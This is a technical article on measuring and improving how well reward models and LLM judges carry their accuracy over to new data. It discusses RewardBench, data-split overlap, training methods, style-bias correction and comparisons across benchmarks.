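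A team can easily inflate its in-domain gain if it splits its data by pair, because different answers to one question can end up in both the training set and the test set. Familiarity with those questions then raises the judge's test score but doesn't help on RewardBench. In this experiment, such a split would have exaggerated the gain by about five points. Splitting by question avoids this by keeping all pairs about a question in the same set.

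### Harder pairs or failed transfer

A negative FutureProof score could mean that the judge's training failed to transfer to strong answers, or that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. The second effect occurs even in models that were not tuned as judges. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 15 such models to accept or reject single solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution.

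Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tend to carry an early mistake through a coherent argument. A judge could therefore lose accuracy on newer models' answers even if it was never tuned.

The untuned models in the experiment by Singh and colleagues show the same thing. This table gives the average DeepScaleR results on unseen questions for the three untuned models and for the nine judges of each kind.

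| | Weak answers | Strong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.1 | 31.6 | −3.5 |
| Tuned on weak answers | 54.5 | 50.9 | −3.6 |
| Tuned on strong answers | 53.4 | 55.0 | +1.6 |

The judges tuned on weak answers scored 3.6 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, but the untuned models also scored 3.5 points lower. Tuning added 19.4 points on weak answers and 19.3 on strong ones, so nearly the whole gain carried over, even though every one of these judges scored lower on strong answers. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned models lost slightly more than the tuned judges, so tuning doesn't explain the drop there either.

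The untuned models are an imperfect control because guessing scores 25% on this measure. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30.8% on weak answers, so its score could fall only 5.8 points before reaching chance. The same increase in difficulty might lower a more accurate judge's score by more. An untuned model that scores about as well as the tuned judge would be a better control, even if it has to be much larger.

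As another control, eight of the nine judges tuned on strong answers did better on strong answers than on weak ones, which would not be expected if strong answers were just harder. Suppose that tuning on the same kind of answers as in the test adds m points, and that strong answers lower any judge's score by d points. When the test switches from weak to strong answers, the judges tuned on weak answers then lose m + d = 3.6 points, while those tuned on strong answers gain m − d = 1.6. This gives m = 2.6 and d = 1.0, so most of the drop would come from the mismatch with the training data.

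This estimate is probably the better one, since it compares judges that are about equally accurate and well above chance. But it assumes that matching answers help equally on both sides and that strong answers are equally hard for every judge. Either way, the mismatch lowers accuracy by far less than tuning raised it. A team can reasonably conclude that an older tuned judge is still much better than an untuned one, and that retraining on current answers would add a few more points.

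The results may not carry over to RewardBench as a whole. Every question had a checkable answer, so the better answer was always the correct one. Both answers in a pair also came from the same model, whereas many RewardBench pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so differences in style can hint at which is better. All the judges used a single format.

### A grid that changes one thing at a time

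A team can apply the same logic to its own judge with a handful of small test sets. Each one starts from the in-domain test and changes a single factor. The team scores both the untuned model and the tuned judge on every set, and calculates how much of the in-domain gain is missing:

$$\text{Shortfall} = (A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{untuned}})_{\text{in domain}} - (A_{\text{tuned}} - A_{\text{untuned}})_{\text{new test}}$$

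A stands for accuracy. The figures in this example are invented, for a judge that rises from 70% to 76% in domain.

| Test | What stays the same | Untuned | Tuned | Gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In domain, unseen questions | – | 70 | 76 | 6 | – |
| Answers from newer models | Questions, format, criterion | 65 | 70 | 5 | 1 |
| Questions on a new subject | Answer models, format, criterion | 68 | 73 | 5 | 1 |
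| Separate grades, not a choice | The pairs and their labels | 64 | 64 | 0 | 6 |
| A different criterion | The pairs, with new labels | 66 | 68 | 2 | 4 |
| Reworded or reformatted answers | Questions, content, labels | 69 | 75 | 6 | 0 |

The tuned judge keeps all but one point of its gain from tuning on newer models' answers, although it scores six points lower there than in domain. Changing the format is a bigger problem because it removes the gain completely.

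*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) offers a good template for the row with new answers. For 200 test items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the flawed answers that GPT-4o had supplied. The questions, correct answers, types of error and prompts stayed the same, and a check by GPT-4o kept the new flaws about as subtle as the old ones (3.88 against 3.82 on average). Seven judges then compared both versions in both orders, and their rankings were mostly similar on the two versions. Matching the subtlety of the errors before judging reduces the risk that the new pairs are harder.

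The format row especially needs the untuned model as a baseline. In *MENLO* (2025), which tested how natural answers sound in 47 languages, untuned models identified the preferred answer up to 18 points more often when they saw both answers together than when they graded each separately. If a tuned judge loses ten points when it switches from comparing answers to grading them separately, the tuning may not have caused the loss. A judge that ranks pairs well still needs this test, because in the essay-grading experiments of *Pair2Score* (2026), how well a model ranked pairs did not predict whether pairwise training would improve its grades.

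*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that models with ordinary chat training passed a basic check when asked which story was better, but all of them failed it when asked which was more creative. Their base models passed both versions. None of these models had been tuned as judges, so the result is mainly a reason to test changes in the question's wording too.

For the last row, a team should change whatever its judge might be using as a shortcut, such as length, headings or a stock phrase. Xu and Gao also made changes that should not have mattered, such as adding a generic sentence before the error instead of after it, and the judges did no worse. This result made it much clearer that the judges depended on where the reasoning stopped.

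Small test sets make it hard to tell a real shortfall from chance. If tuning changes a quarter of the verdicts, the gain on 500 pairs has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the shortfall between two such sets has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A shortfall of less than six points could be due to chance. With 2,500 pairs per set, the standard error of the shortfall falls to 1.4 points, and the shortfalls in the format and criterion rows would be distinguishable from chance. Rows that reuse the in-domain pairs are usually more precise, because the same pairs appear on both sides of the comparison.

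If no single change produces a shortfall as large as the one on RewardBench, the cause may be a combination of changes, such as a new format and longer answers. The team can then start from the in-domain test and add changes one at a time until the gain disappears.

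## Training reward models whose accuracy carries over

If a team has ruled out noise, overlap and a lack of room to improve, and its gain still doesn't extend beyond the training source, it has to change how it trains. Few papers vary one training choice at a time and report both an in-domain score and a RewardBench score. The results of those that do mostly favour methods that preserve the base model's existing abilities. These papers also report several cases where training badly damaged an evaluator but barely changed its in-domain score.

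### Lessons from the older preference sets

UltraRM-13b was trained on the training splits of Anthropic's preference data, Stanford Human Preferences and OpenAI's summarisation data. Prior Sets consists mostly of the matching test splits, so it is close to an in-domain test for this model. The table uses scores published by Lambert and colleagues to compare UltraRM-13b with a smaller reward model that did not train on these datasets and with a large DPO model.

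| | UltraRM-13b | Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Tülu 2 DPO 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Sets | 72.9 | 67.9 | 52.8 |
| Chat | 96.4 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Chat Hard | 55.5 | 45.6 | 60.5 |
| Safety | 56.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 62.4 | 58.0 | 74.1 |
| Mean of the four main sections | 67.6 | 71.9 | 79.0 |

UltraRM scores five points higher than Starling on Prior Sets but four points lower on the main benchmark. UltraRM's scores are slightly different in the paper's subset results, at 58.6 on Chat Hard and 54.3 on Safety, and correcting the swapped XSTest counts raises the Safety score to 58.0, but these differences don't change the overall comparison.

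UltraRM scores higher than Starling on Chat Hard and Reasoning. It trails overall only because of Safety, where it scores responses by a different standard, so its lower overall score doesn't show that the older data fails to transfer in general. More varied chat data would probably not have fixed the Safety deficit, but preference pairs that favour refusing dangerous requests might have.

DPO models show the opposite pattern. Most score between 41 and 57 on Prior Sets, close to guessing, although some do well on the main sections. Noisy labels can't be the whole reason, because Starling-RM-34B reached 71.4 without training on those sets. Unfamiliar answers may be part of it. Stanford Human Preferences, one of these sets, consists of Reddit comments, which look very little like a chat model's answers. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, cited in the survey by Liu and colleagues, the implicit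 rewards of DPO models lost up to 7% accuracy on answers from a different policy and generalised worse than explicit reward models.

If a DPO model scores poorly, a team should check how it computed the scores before attributing the result to training. When Lambert and colleagues left out the reference model's probabilities, the average score fell by 4.5 to 18 points.

The same paper compares Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta, which differ only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback data. Alpha scored 74.3 on Safety and beta scored 61.0, a gap the paper links to the removal of refusals from the data. Beta scored 3.7 points higher on Chat. Five models of about this size finished their training with DPO on UltraFeedback, and their total scores range from 66.4 to 73.4. Their base models and earlier instruction tuning differed, so a team that compares its new method with someone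 else's model on the same preference data could easily credit the method with a gain that came from a better starting model.

### Written reasoning or a single number

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, kept the starting point fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs in several ways:

- A scalar reward model learnt to score each answer, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
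- A label-only judge read both answers and learnt to output the label of the better one, with no reasoning.
- Two judges wrote their reasoning before the verdict and learnt from their own attempts, one by SFT and one by DPO.

| Training | In domain | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None, verdict only | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| None, reasoning before the verdict | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 73–74 | below 78.9 |
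| Label-only judge | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| SFT on its own reasoning | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| DPO on its own reasoning | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Three of the trained evaluators are practically tied in domain, but the DPO judge leads on RewardBench. Compared with the untrained judge that reasons first, it gained 6.1 points in domain and 4.1 on RewardBench. Its errors fell by 19% in domain and 18% on RewardBench, so by this measure the improvement transferred almost completely. In one place, the paper gives the untrained judge's RewardBench score as 75.2%, which would make the gain there larger. The label-only judge reduced errors by about 18% in domain but 5% on RewardBench.

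One of the paper's examples shows what the DPO judge may have learnt. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names two, and the other names three in a fuller sentence. The untrained judge preferred the longer answer for its detail, whereas the DPO judge took account of the number the user had asked for.

The three-point lead over the label-only judge depends on majority voting. The judges that write reasoning evaluated each pair 32 times and took a majority vote, which added 1.6 points in domain and 3.8 on RewardBench. A single judgment would therefore score about 78%, slightly below the label-only judge, which gains nothing from repeated attempts. Most of the lead also comes from the Safety section, where the DPO judge scored 91.0 and the best evaluator without reasoning scored 81.8, a difference worth 2.3 points in a four-section mean.

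Mahan and colleagues found much stronger evidence in a second experiment, when they repeated the training on UltraInteract, a dataset of step-by-step work on mathematics, code and logic.

| Training | In domain | RewardBench, Reasoning | RewardBench, other sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning before the verdict | 68.8 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Scalar reward model | about 94 | below 50 | – |
| Label-only judge | about 94 | 70.8 | – |
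| DPO on its own reasoning | 90.2 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

The scalar reward model had one of the best in-domain scores but did worse than guessing on new reasoning problems. PRM Math may explain part of this, because an evaluator that has learnt to expect machine-written working can score far below 50% on it. But the DPO judge, trained on the same pairs, gained more than ten points on reasoning and lost three on the other sections. Voting added about five points in this experiment, far too little to explain the DPO judge's 16-point lead over the label-only judge.

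### Whose reasoning the judge imitates

How well a judge's accuracy carries over also depends on the reasoning it trains on. In one variant, Mahan and colleagues gave a model the correct verdict, asked it to write a justification, and trained the judge on these justifications. This judge matched the DPO judge in domain on both datasets but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. The paper suggests that the justifications differed from what the judge would have written itself, so it could reproduce them on familiar pairs but produced reasoning unlike anything in its training on new ones.

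They also tried other models as the source of the first round of reasoning. In later rounds the judge trained on its own.

| First-round source | In domain, rounds 1 to 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself (Llama 8B) | 68.6, 67.7, 67.4 | 77.3, 77.6, 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5, 70.1, 69.6 | 77.1, 68.8, 63.4 |
| GPT-4 | 62.9, 68.6, 71.7 | 69.6, 75.6, 78.3 |

The GPT-4 row fits the paper's explanation, because accuracy recovered once the judge returned to its own reasoning. The Llama 70B row doesn't. There the judge also returned to its own reasoning, and lost almost 14 points on RewardBench while its in-domain score fell by less than one. The paper describes this only as somewhat worse generalisation and doesn't explain it. A team that picked its training round by in-domain accuracy would have had no warning, so it needs at least one out-of-distribution validation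 set while it trains. (RewardBench itself should stay out of that role if the team wants to report it later.)

### Keeping the language model's original ability

Scalar reward models need much less compute to run than judges that generate text, so making them transfer better would be useful. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness in how developers usually build them. The new layer that outputs the score starts with random weights. As it learns, the gradients passed back through it also change the rest of the network, which can distort features the model learned during its much broader original training.

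Their remedy is to keep the old output layer, which predicts words, next to the new one. Both read the same hidden states, the network's internal representation of the text. The training loss combines the two tasks:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)\big)$$

L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss, and α sets the balance between the two tasks. In the second formula, π is the probability that the old layer gives to the chosen answer, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A long answer has a very small probability, so log π is a large negative number and the formula is very close to −β log π, the ordinary text-generation loss multiplied by β. In effect, the model must stay able to write the chosen answer while it learns to score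 it.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 or 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. Each cell shows the score without the extra loss, then with it. The last column shows a variant with a simpler, linear scoring layer.

| Base model and pairs | In domain | RewardBench | RewardBench, linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 72.1 → 73.2 | 68.2 → 70.8 | 71.5 |
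| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 68.8 → 71.5 | 64.5 → 66.8 | 69.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | – | 76.3 → 77.6 | 79.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | – | 68.2 → 78.4 | 78.3 |

When trained on 400,000 pairs, the Gemma model gained more on RewardBench than in domain, the reverse of the usual problem. The extra loss also made the method depend much less on the amount of data. Mistral trained on 40,000 pairs with the extra loss beat Mistral trained on 400,000 pairs with the ordinary loss.

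Half of the ten-point gain in the last row comes from Reasoning, which rose from 57.9 to 78.6, but that score was unstable with so few pairs. Label smoothing, a standard way to discourage overconfident scores, raised Reasoning to 79.7 without any text loss, while a loss that requires a wider margin between the two answers lowered it to 43.6. The gains on Chat (7.5 points) and Safety (8.9) are better evidence for the method, because none of the simpler alternatives came close to matching both.

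Freezing the whole base model doesn't work either. When Yang and colleagues trained only the scoring layer, in-domain accuracy fell to about 64%, the worst result of all. Averaging three separately trained reward models did about as well as the text loss for Gemma with 400,000 pairs (71.0 on RewardBench), but it takes three times as much compute to train and run.

The method also worked on a larger model, where it raised the total RewardBench score to 87.0, from 84.7 for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which has the same base model and training data. Most of the increase came from a six-point gain on Reasoning. The training data shares many prompts with RewardBench, but both models used it, so the overlap doesn't explain the difference. The text loss is therefore a sensible first option for a team with a scalar reward model and a small dataset.

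### Judges that learn to reason by reinforcement learning

Since 2025 many teams have trained judges with reinforcement learning, so that the judge learns by trial and error which reasoning leads to correct verdicts. This avoids the imitation problem above, because the judge trains on its own text. The recipes differ in what they reward. J1 rewards the judge for preferring the same answer when the two swap places. CompassJudger-2 combines imitation of curated judgments with rewards for verdicts that a program can check. RM-R1, compared with OpenReward earlier, reasons before it chooses.

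*JudgePanel* breaks one such recipe into steps. Several strong models first write independent evaluations of answer pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on chatbot answers. The models then discuss any disagreement, and a final judge decides if they can't agree. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human label, and trained Qwen3-14B to write the whole discussion by itself.

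Reinforcement learning then used four rewards. One gives partial credit when the panel had the right majority at some stage and then lost it. Another subtracts points when discussion leads the panel to abandon a correct verdict. The other two concern the discussion's quality and format. During training, the algorithm shifts weight towards the rewards furthest from their targets.

| Training of Qwen3-14B | RewardBench |
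|---|---|
| None | 86.2 |
| SFT on verdicts only | 87.8 |
| SFT on one model's reasoning | 88.1 |
| SFT on independent evaluations with a majority vote | 88.5 |
| SFT on panel discussions | 89.5 |
| Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 91.3 |
| The same, then adaptation to the benchmark's domain | 93.3 |

Adding one model's written reasoning to the verdicts gained 0.3 points, which is within the noise. Panel discussions scored 1.0 point above the majority vote, and reinforcement learning added another 1.8. In total, the judge gained 5.1 points over the untrained model, many times the standard error of roughly half a point. None of the training pairs came from RewardBench, so this gain carried over from other data.

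For the last row, the researchers collected 200 to 500 labelled examples for each benchmark from related but separate datasets and briefly trained the judge further on them, producing a different judge for each benchmark. The 93.3 shows how well the judge can specialise, so the score to compare with a judge that has had no such extra training is 91.3.

Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee a better score on RewardBench. In the same paper's tests, JudgeLRM-7B scored 76.3, below the 78.8 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model it started from, even though its training data overlaps substantially with the benchmark. CompassJudger-2-7B started from the same model and scored 89.2. *JudgePanel* concludes that reinforcement learning needs good supervised training first. That may be right, but the two judges were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

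### Does reasoning itself improve transfer?

Papers on reasoning judges often say that these judges generalise better than scalar reward models. A fair test needs to use the same base model for both, since newer judges tend to start from newer, stronger models. The survey by Liu and colleagues collects nine such comparisons from two papers. Each used both kinds of evaluator to pick among sampled solutions or guide a search for them, and recorded how often the outcome was correct. The generative evaluator won all nine, by an average of 4.7 points on the five familiar tasks and 5.4 on the four unfamiliar ones. (Liu and colleagues read many of the figures off published graphs.) The generative evaluators were therefore better overall, but their lead hardly grew on unfamiliar tasks.

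Results on Chinese legal tasks are less favourable. *LegalRewardBench* tested two evaluators built on Qwen3-8B, neither specialised for law. Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM, which reasons in text, scored 78.3%, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which outputs a number, scored 78.1%. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 68.2%, only 2.4 points more than the untuned model it started from. With 1,331 pairs, a gain of that size could be due to chance.

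The base model mattered far more. Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.9%, more than seven points below the Qwen3 version trained on the same preference data. Skywork's own tests ranked the two in the opposite order. Qwen3 is probably better at Chinese, which may explain the difference. The choice of base model can change the result by more than most training methods do, and the best base depends on the target domain.

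Computation per verdict is another confound. In some models, long reasoning can be switched on and off, which isolates its effect without any change in training. In the survey's tests, switching it on raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at judging code from 69.5% to 81.3%, but at judging mathematics only from 69.4% to 71.0%. On *LegalRewardBench*, the same model scored 0.9 points lower with reasoning on. A judge that reasons at length should therefore be compared with its base model using the same reasoning budget and number of votes. Otherwise, part of the apparent gain from training may come from extra computation.

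Overlapping data, as with RM-R1, is another reason to doubt published rankings. The UltraInteract experiment remains the best evidence that reasoning can help transfer, because its evaluators shared a base model and training pairs, and the gap between them was too large for voting to explain. However, it used step-by-step problems, where writing out the reasoning is a natural way to check an answer, and the evidence that reasoning helps transfer in open-ended chat is much weaker.

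### When data from the right domain doesn't help

An evaluator that does badly in a new domain can be trained on data from that domain. *LegalRewardBench* tried this with about 39,000 legal preference pairs, 33,000 from judicial examinations and 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing legal dataset. Two models generated a total of six answers to each question, and GPT-5.2 scored them against a reference answer. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers then trained a scalar reward model and used GRPO to train a judge that writes its reasoning.

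| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| No training, reference answer in the prompt | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Judge, 6,000 pairs | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Judge, 39,000 pairs | 79.0 | 70.8 |

The paper describes the gains as limited and inconsistent. That description fits Qwen3-8B, where scalar training lowered scores and the judge gained at most 3.3 points. But on the older Qwen2.5, scalar training added about seven points and beat both judges. A team that tested only one of these base models would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which method to use.

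The untrained models are ten points apart, but after scalar training on 39,000 pairs both score about 73%. The reward model seems to have learnt roughly what it could from the legal pairs and lost most of Qwen3's initial advantage. The trained judges, by contrast, stayed eight points apart. This fits the idea that scalar training discards useful abilities, which would explain why it helps a weak base model and hurts a strong one. Two base models are too few to establish this, and the experiment didn't include the text loss, which would have helped test it.

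Putting the reference answer in the prompt, without any training, added 6.6 points for Qwen3 and 5.3 for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, this beat every trained version. Many domains have no reference answers, but where they exist, a team should try adding them to the prompt before collecting preference pairs.

### Removing a preference for style

Some failures to transfer have a known cause, such as a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for longer answers. The researchers changed how much each existing pair counts in training instead of collecting better pairs.

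They first trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on version 0.2 of the Skywork data. They then sampled many slightly altered versions of its weights and recorded how the losses on different examples rose and fell together. For a training pair z, they estimated

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\ \ell_z(w) - L(w)\big]$$

where w stands for the model's weights, ℓ_z is the loss on that pair, L is the average training loss, and φ is the loss on some set of test pairs. Suppose the altered versions that do well on pair z also tend to do well on the test set. The covariance is then positive and χ negative, which means that giving pair z more weight should lower the test loss.

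The test sets came from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the wrong answer has it in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. Wang and colleagues solved for the training-data weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, then retrained it on the reweighted data. In another version, they set separate targets for each subject area. The table gives means over five training runs.

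| | Ordinary training | Reweighted | Reweighted, finer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the method removed much of the style preference. But it didn't make the model better at recognising good content. Accuracy rose 14 points on Hard but fell 14 on Easy, and it fell slightly on Normal pairs, where style doesn't help.

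The researchers chose the weights using losses on RM-Bench, so RM-Bench scores are close to in-domain results. Both reweighted models did worse on RewardBench 2, the independent test. The finer version had the best overall RM-Bench score but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. The standard error was about half a point over five paired runs, so random variation between training runs does not explain the loss.

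On the original RewardBench, a similar change could raise the Chat Hard score and lower the Chat score, so a team that removes a length bias should check the subset scores before interpreting an unchanged total.

The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, a team can also trace side effects. Wang and colleagues traced a collapse on harmless safety prompts to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by ablation.

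### When a narrow evaluator is the right choice

An evaluator's accuracy doesn't have to carry over to other domains if it will only be used on one kind of input. In the UltraInteract experiment, the scalar reward model did worse than guessing on RewardBench's Reasoning section but was right about 94% of the time in domain, against 90.2% for the DPO judge. It made nearly 40% fewer errors in domain and needs no written reasoning, let alone 32 rounds of it, so it is the better evaluator for a team that only has to rank solutions of that kind.

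The same applies to an evaluator that is one part of a larger system. Lambert and colleagues note that some developers leave safety to a separate classifier, so comparing full RewardBench scores may be unfair. They suggest testing each component on the sections that cover what it is responsible for. By that standard, UltraRM's low Safety score would matter little in a system where another component blocks dangerous answers.

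This only works while the evaluator keeps getting the same kinds of input. New answer models, new subjects or a change in what users want can make a narrow evaluator less accurate without affecting its score on the old test set. The team needs a steady supply of freshly labelled cases from actual use, and a fallback for inputs the evaluator wasn't built for. Reinforcement learning is the riskiest use, because the policy's answers change as it trains and may soon look unlike the evaluator's training data.

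Often a team can avoid the choice by keeping a general judge and adding a small specialised component. *JudgePanel* adapts to each domain with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This training takes about five minutes per domain on eight H200 processors, though running the panel to write the training discussions takes additional compute. The team can switch the extra weights off outside that domain, so a drop on RewardBench with them switched on would be no reason to discard them.

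## Choosing further benchmarks to test transfer

A higher RewardBench score often doesn't come with higher scores on other benchmarks. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. The scores were positively related overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes hardly changed.

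The newer benchmarks include RewardBench 2, which has four answers per prompt, and RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. JudgeBench has difficult pairs of answers in which only one is correct, and RMB covers everyday requests. PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has one part based on human votes and another based on checkable answers. Most figures in the table come from Liu and colleagues, but QRM-Gemma-2-27B's results on the newer benchmarks come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

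| Evaluator | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 |
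| J1-Llama-8B | 85.7 | – | 73.4 | 42.0 | – | 60.3 | 59.2 |

INF-ORM leads the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model by almost five points on RewardBench but trails it on five of the other six tests. Training data that overlaps with the benchmarks might explain some of this reversal, given the dispute over Skywork's data. But GPT-4o, which scores eight points below INF-ORM on RewardBench, also beats it on RMB and both parts of PPE.

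Liu and colleagues call the correlations between benchmarks weak. Their main table has complete results for eight older open reward models, which score between 89 and 95 on RewardBench. Calculated from those figures, the correlations between RewardBench and the other tests vary widely, and adding QRM-Gemma-2-27B changes several of them completely. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation.)

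| Correlation of RewardBench with | Eight models | With QRM-Gemma-2-27B added |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| RMB | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| JudgeBench | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| RM-Bench | 0.07 | −0.05 |

Relying on any one of these coefficients would be unwise. QRM's near-chance results on PPE and RMB might come from a mistake in running the model, since it does well on RewardBench 2. The correlations with RM-Bench and PPE Correctness are low with or without QRM, so those two tests probably add the most information beyond a RewardBench score.

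Testing on more benchmarks can also change the conclusion from a single experiment. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tuned a small model that picks answers by comparing embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from the Skywork data. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 76.4% on held-out pairs from the same source but fell by 2.8 points on RewardBench. The model also gained 3.5 points on RewardBench 2, 3.1 on RM-Bench and 6.0 on JudgeBench, so testing on RewardBench alone would have made the tuning look like a failure. Before tuning, the model was close to guessing on the three benchmarks where it gained, so this example is weak evidence about strong judges.

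*J1* (2025) shows the opposite pattern. Its 8-billion-parameter judge scored 16.2 points higher on RewardBench than the Llama model it started from, but only about four points higher on each part of PPE. The paper used RewardBench accuracy to choose between versions of the judge, so the RewardBench gain may slightly overstate the improvement.

### What 42 means on JudgeBench

J1-Llama-8B's score of 42.0 on JudgeBench is better than guessing, even though it is below 50%, because *J1* reports consistent accuracy, for which the guessing baseline is 25%. Even whether the judge improved depends on the measure used.

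| Measure on JudgeBench | Untuned Llama-3.1-8B | J1-Llama-8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 67.4 | 63.1 | −4.3 |
| Second order | 42.3 | 51.4 | +9.1 |
| Average of the two orders | 54.9 | 57.3 | +2.4 |
| Right in both orders | 32.3 | 42.0 | +9.7 |

The untuned model strongly favours one position, which raises its score in the first order and lowers it in the second. A team that tested only the first order would conclude that training had made the judge worse.

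A judge that is right in only one order of the two answers is usually right by luck. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. Their verdicts matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the answers didn't change the verdict, and on 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did.

Papers score and average JudgeBench results differently. *RTLC* (2026) reports plain pairwise accuracy, so its guessing baseline is 50%. *GRP* (2025) counts a pair as correct only if the judge gives the correct verdict in both response orders, and notes that this is stricter than the original JudgeBench rule. Liu and colleagues give JudgeBench's four categories equal weight, although there are 154 knowledge pairs and only 42 coding pairs. This gives GPT-4o a score of 59.8, whereas it judges about 56.6% of all 350 pairs correctly.

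JudgeBench is worth this effort because its pairs offer few stylistic cues. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, GPT-4o in the most common version. For the knowledge category, the researchers sampled answers to 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, and GPT-4o gave both a right and a wrong answer to only 347 of them. They kept 11 pairs from each of 14 disciplines. When *JudgeBench* (2024) enlarged this category from 154 to 770 pairs, the judges' ranking stayed the same, but GPT-4o's score fell by four points.

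### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* came out in 2025 and appeared at ICLR in 2026. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased requests that people typed to chatbots, collected with their consent. The answers come from 20 models and a few human writers. In all but one domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the evaluator passes only if it ranks the correct one first, so guessing scores 25%.

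The last column gives the highest score for each domain in the tables of that paper and of Liu and colleagues.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error, according to two language models | 87.9 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 67.8 |
| Math | 183 | Its result is wrong | 89.8 |
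| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request it should refuse | 97.3 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different prompt | 99.2 |
| Ties | 102 | It isn't one of several acceptable answers | 90.6 |

Some wrong answers in Factuality come from models told to make subtle mistakes. In the instruction-following domain, a program checks whether answers follow the rules. For Math, the researchers used majority voting to find likely correct answers and then checked every example by hand. Focus uses a method from LLMBar, the source of most of RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

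Ties contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which have several correct answers. Its score combines two tests. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and "brown" 3.8, it passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the spread of 0.8. In training, such a model would push a policy towards "red" more strongly than away from "brown".

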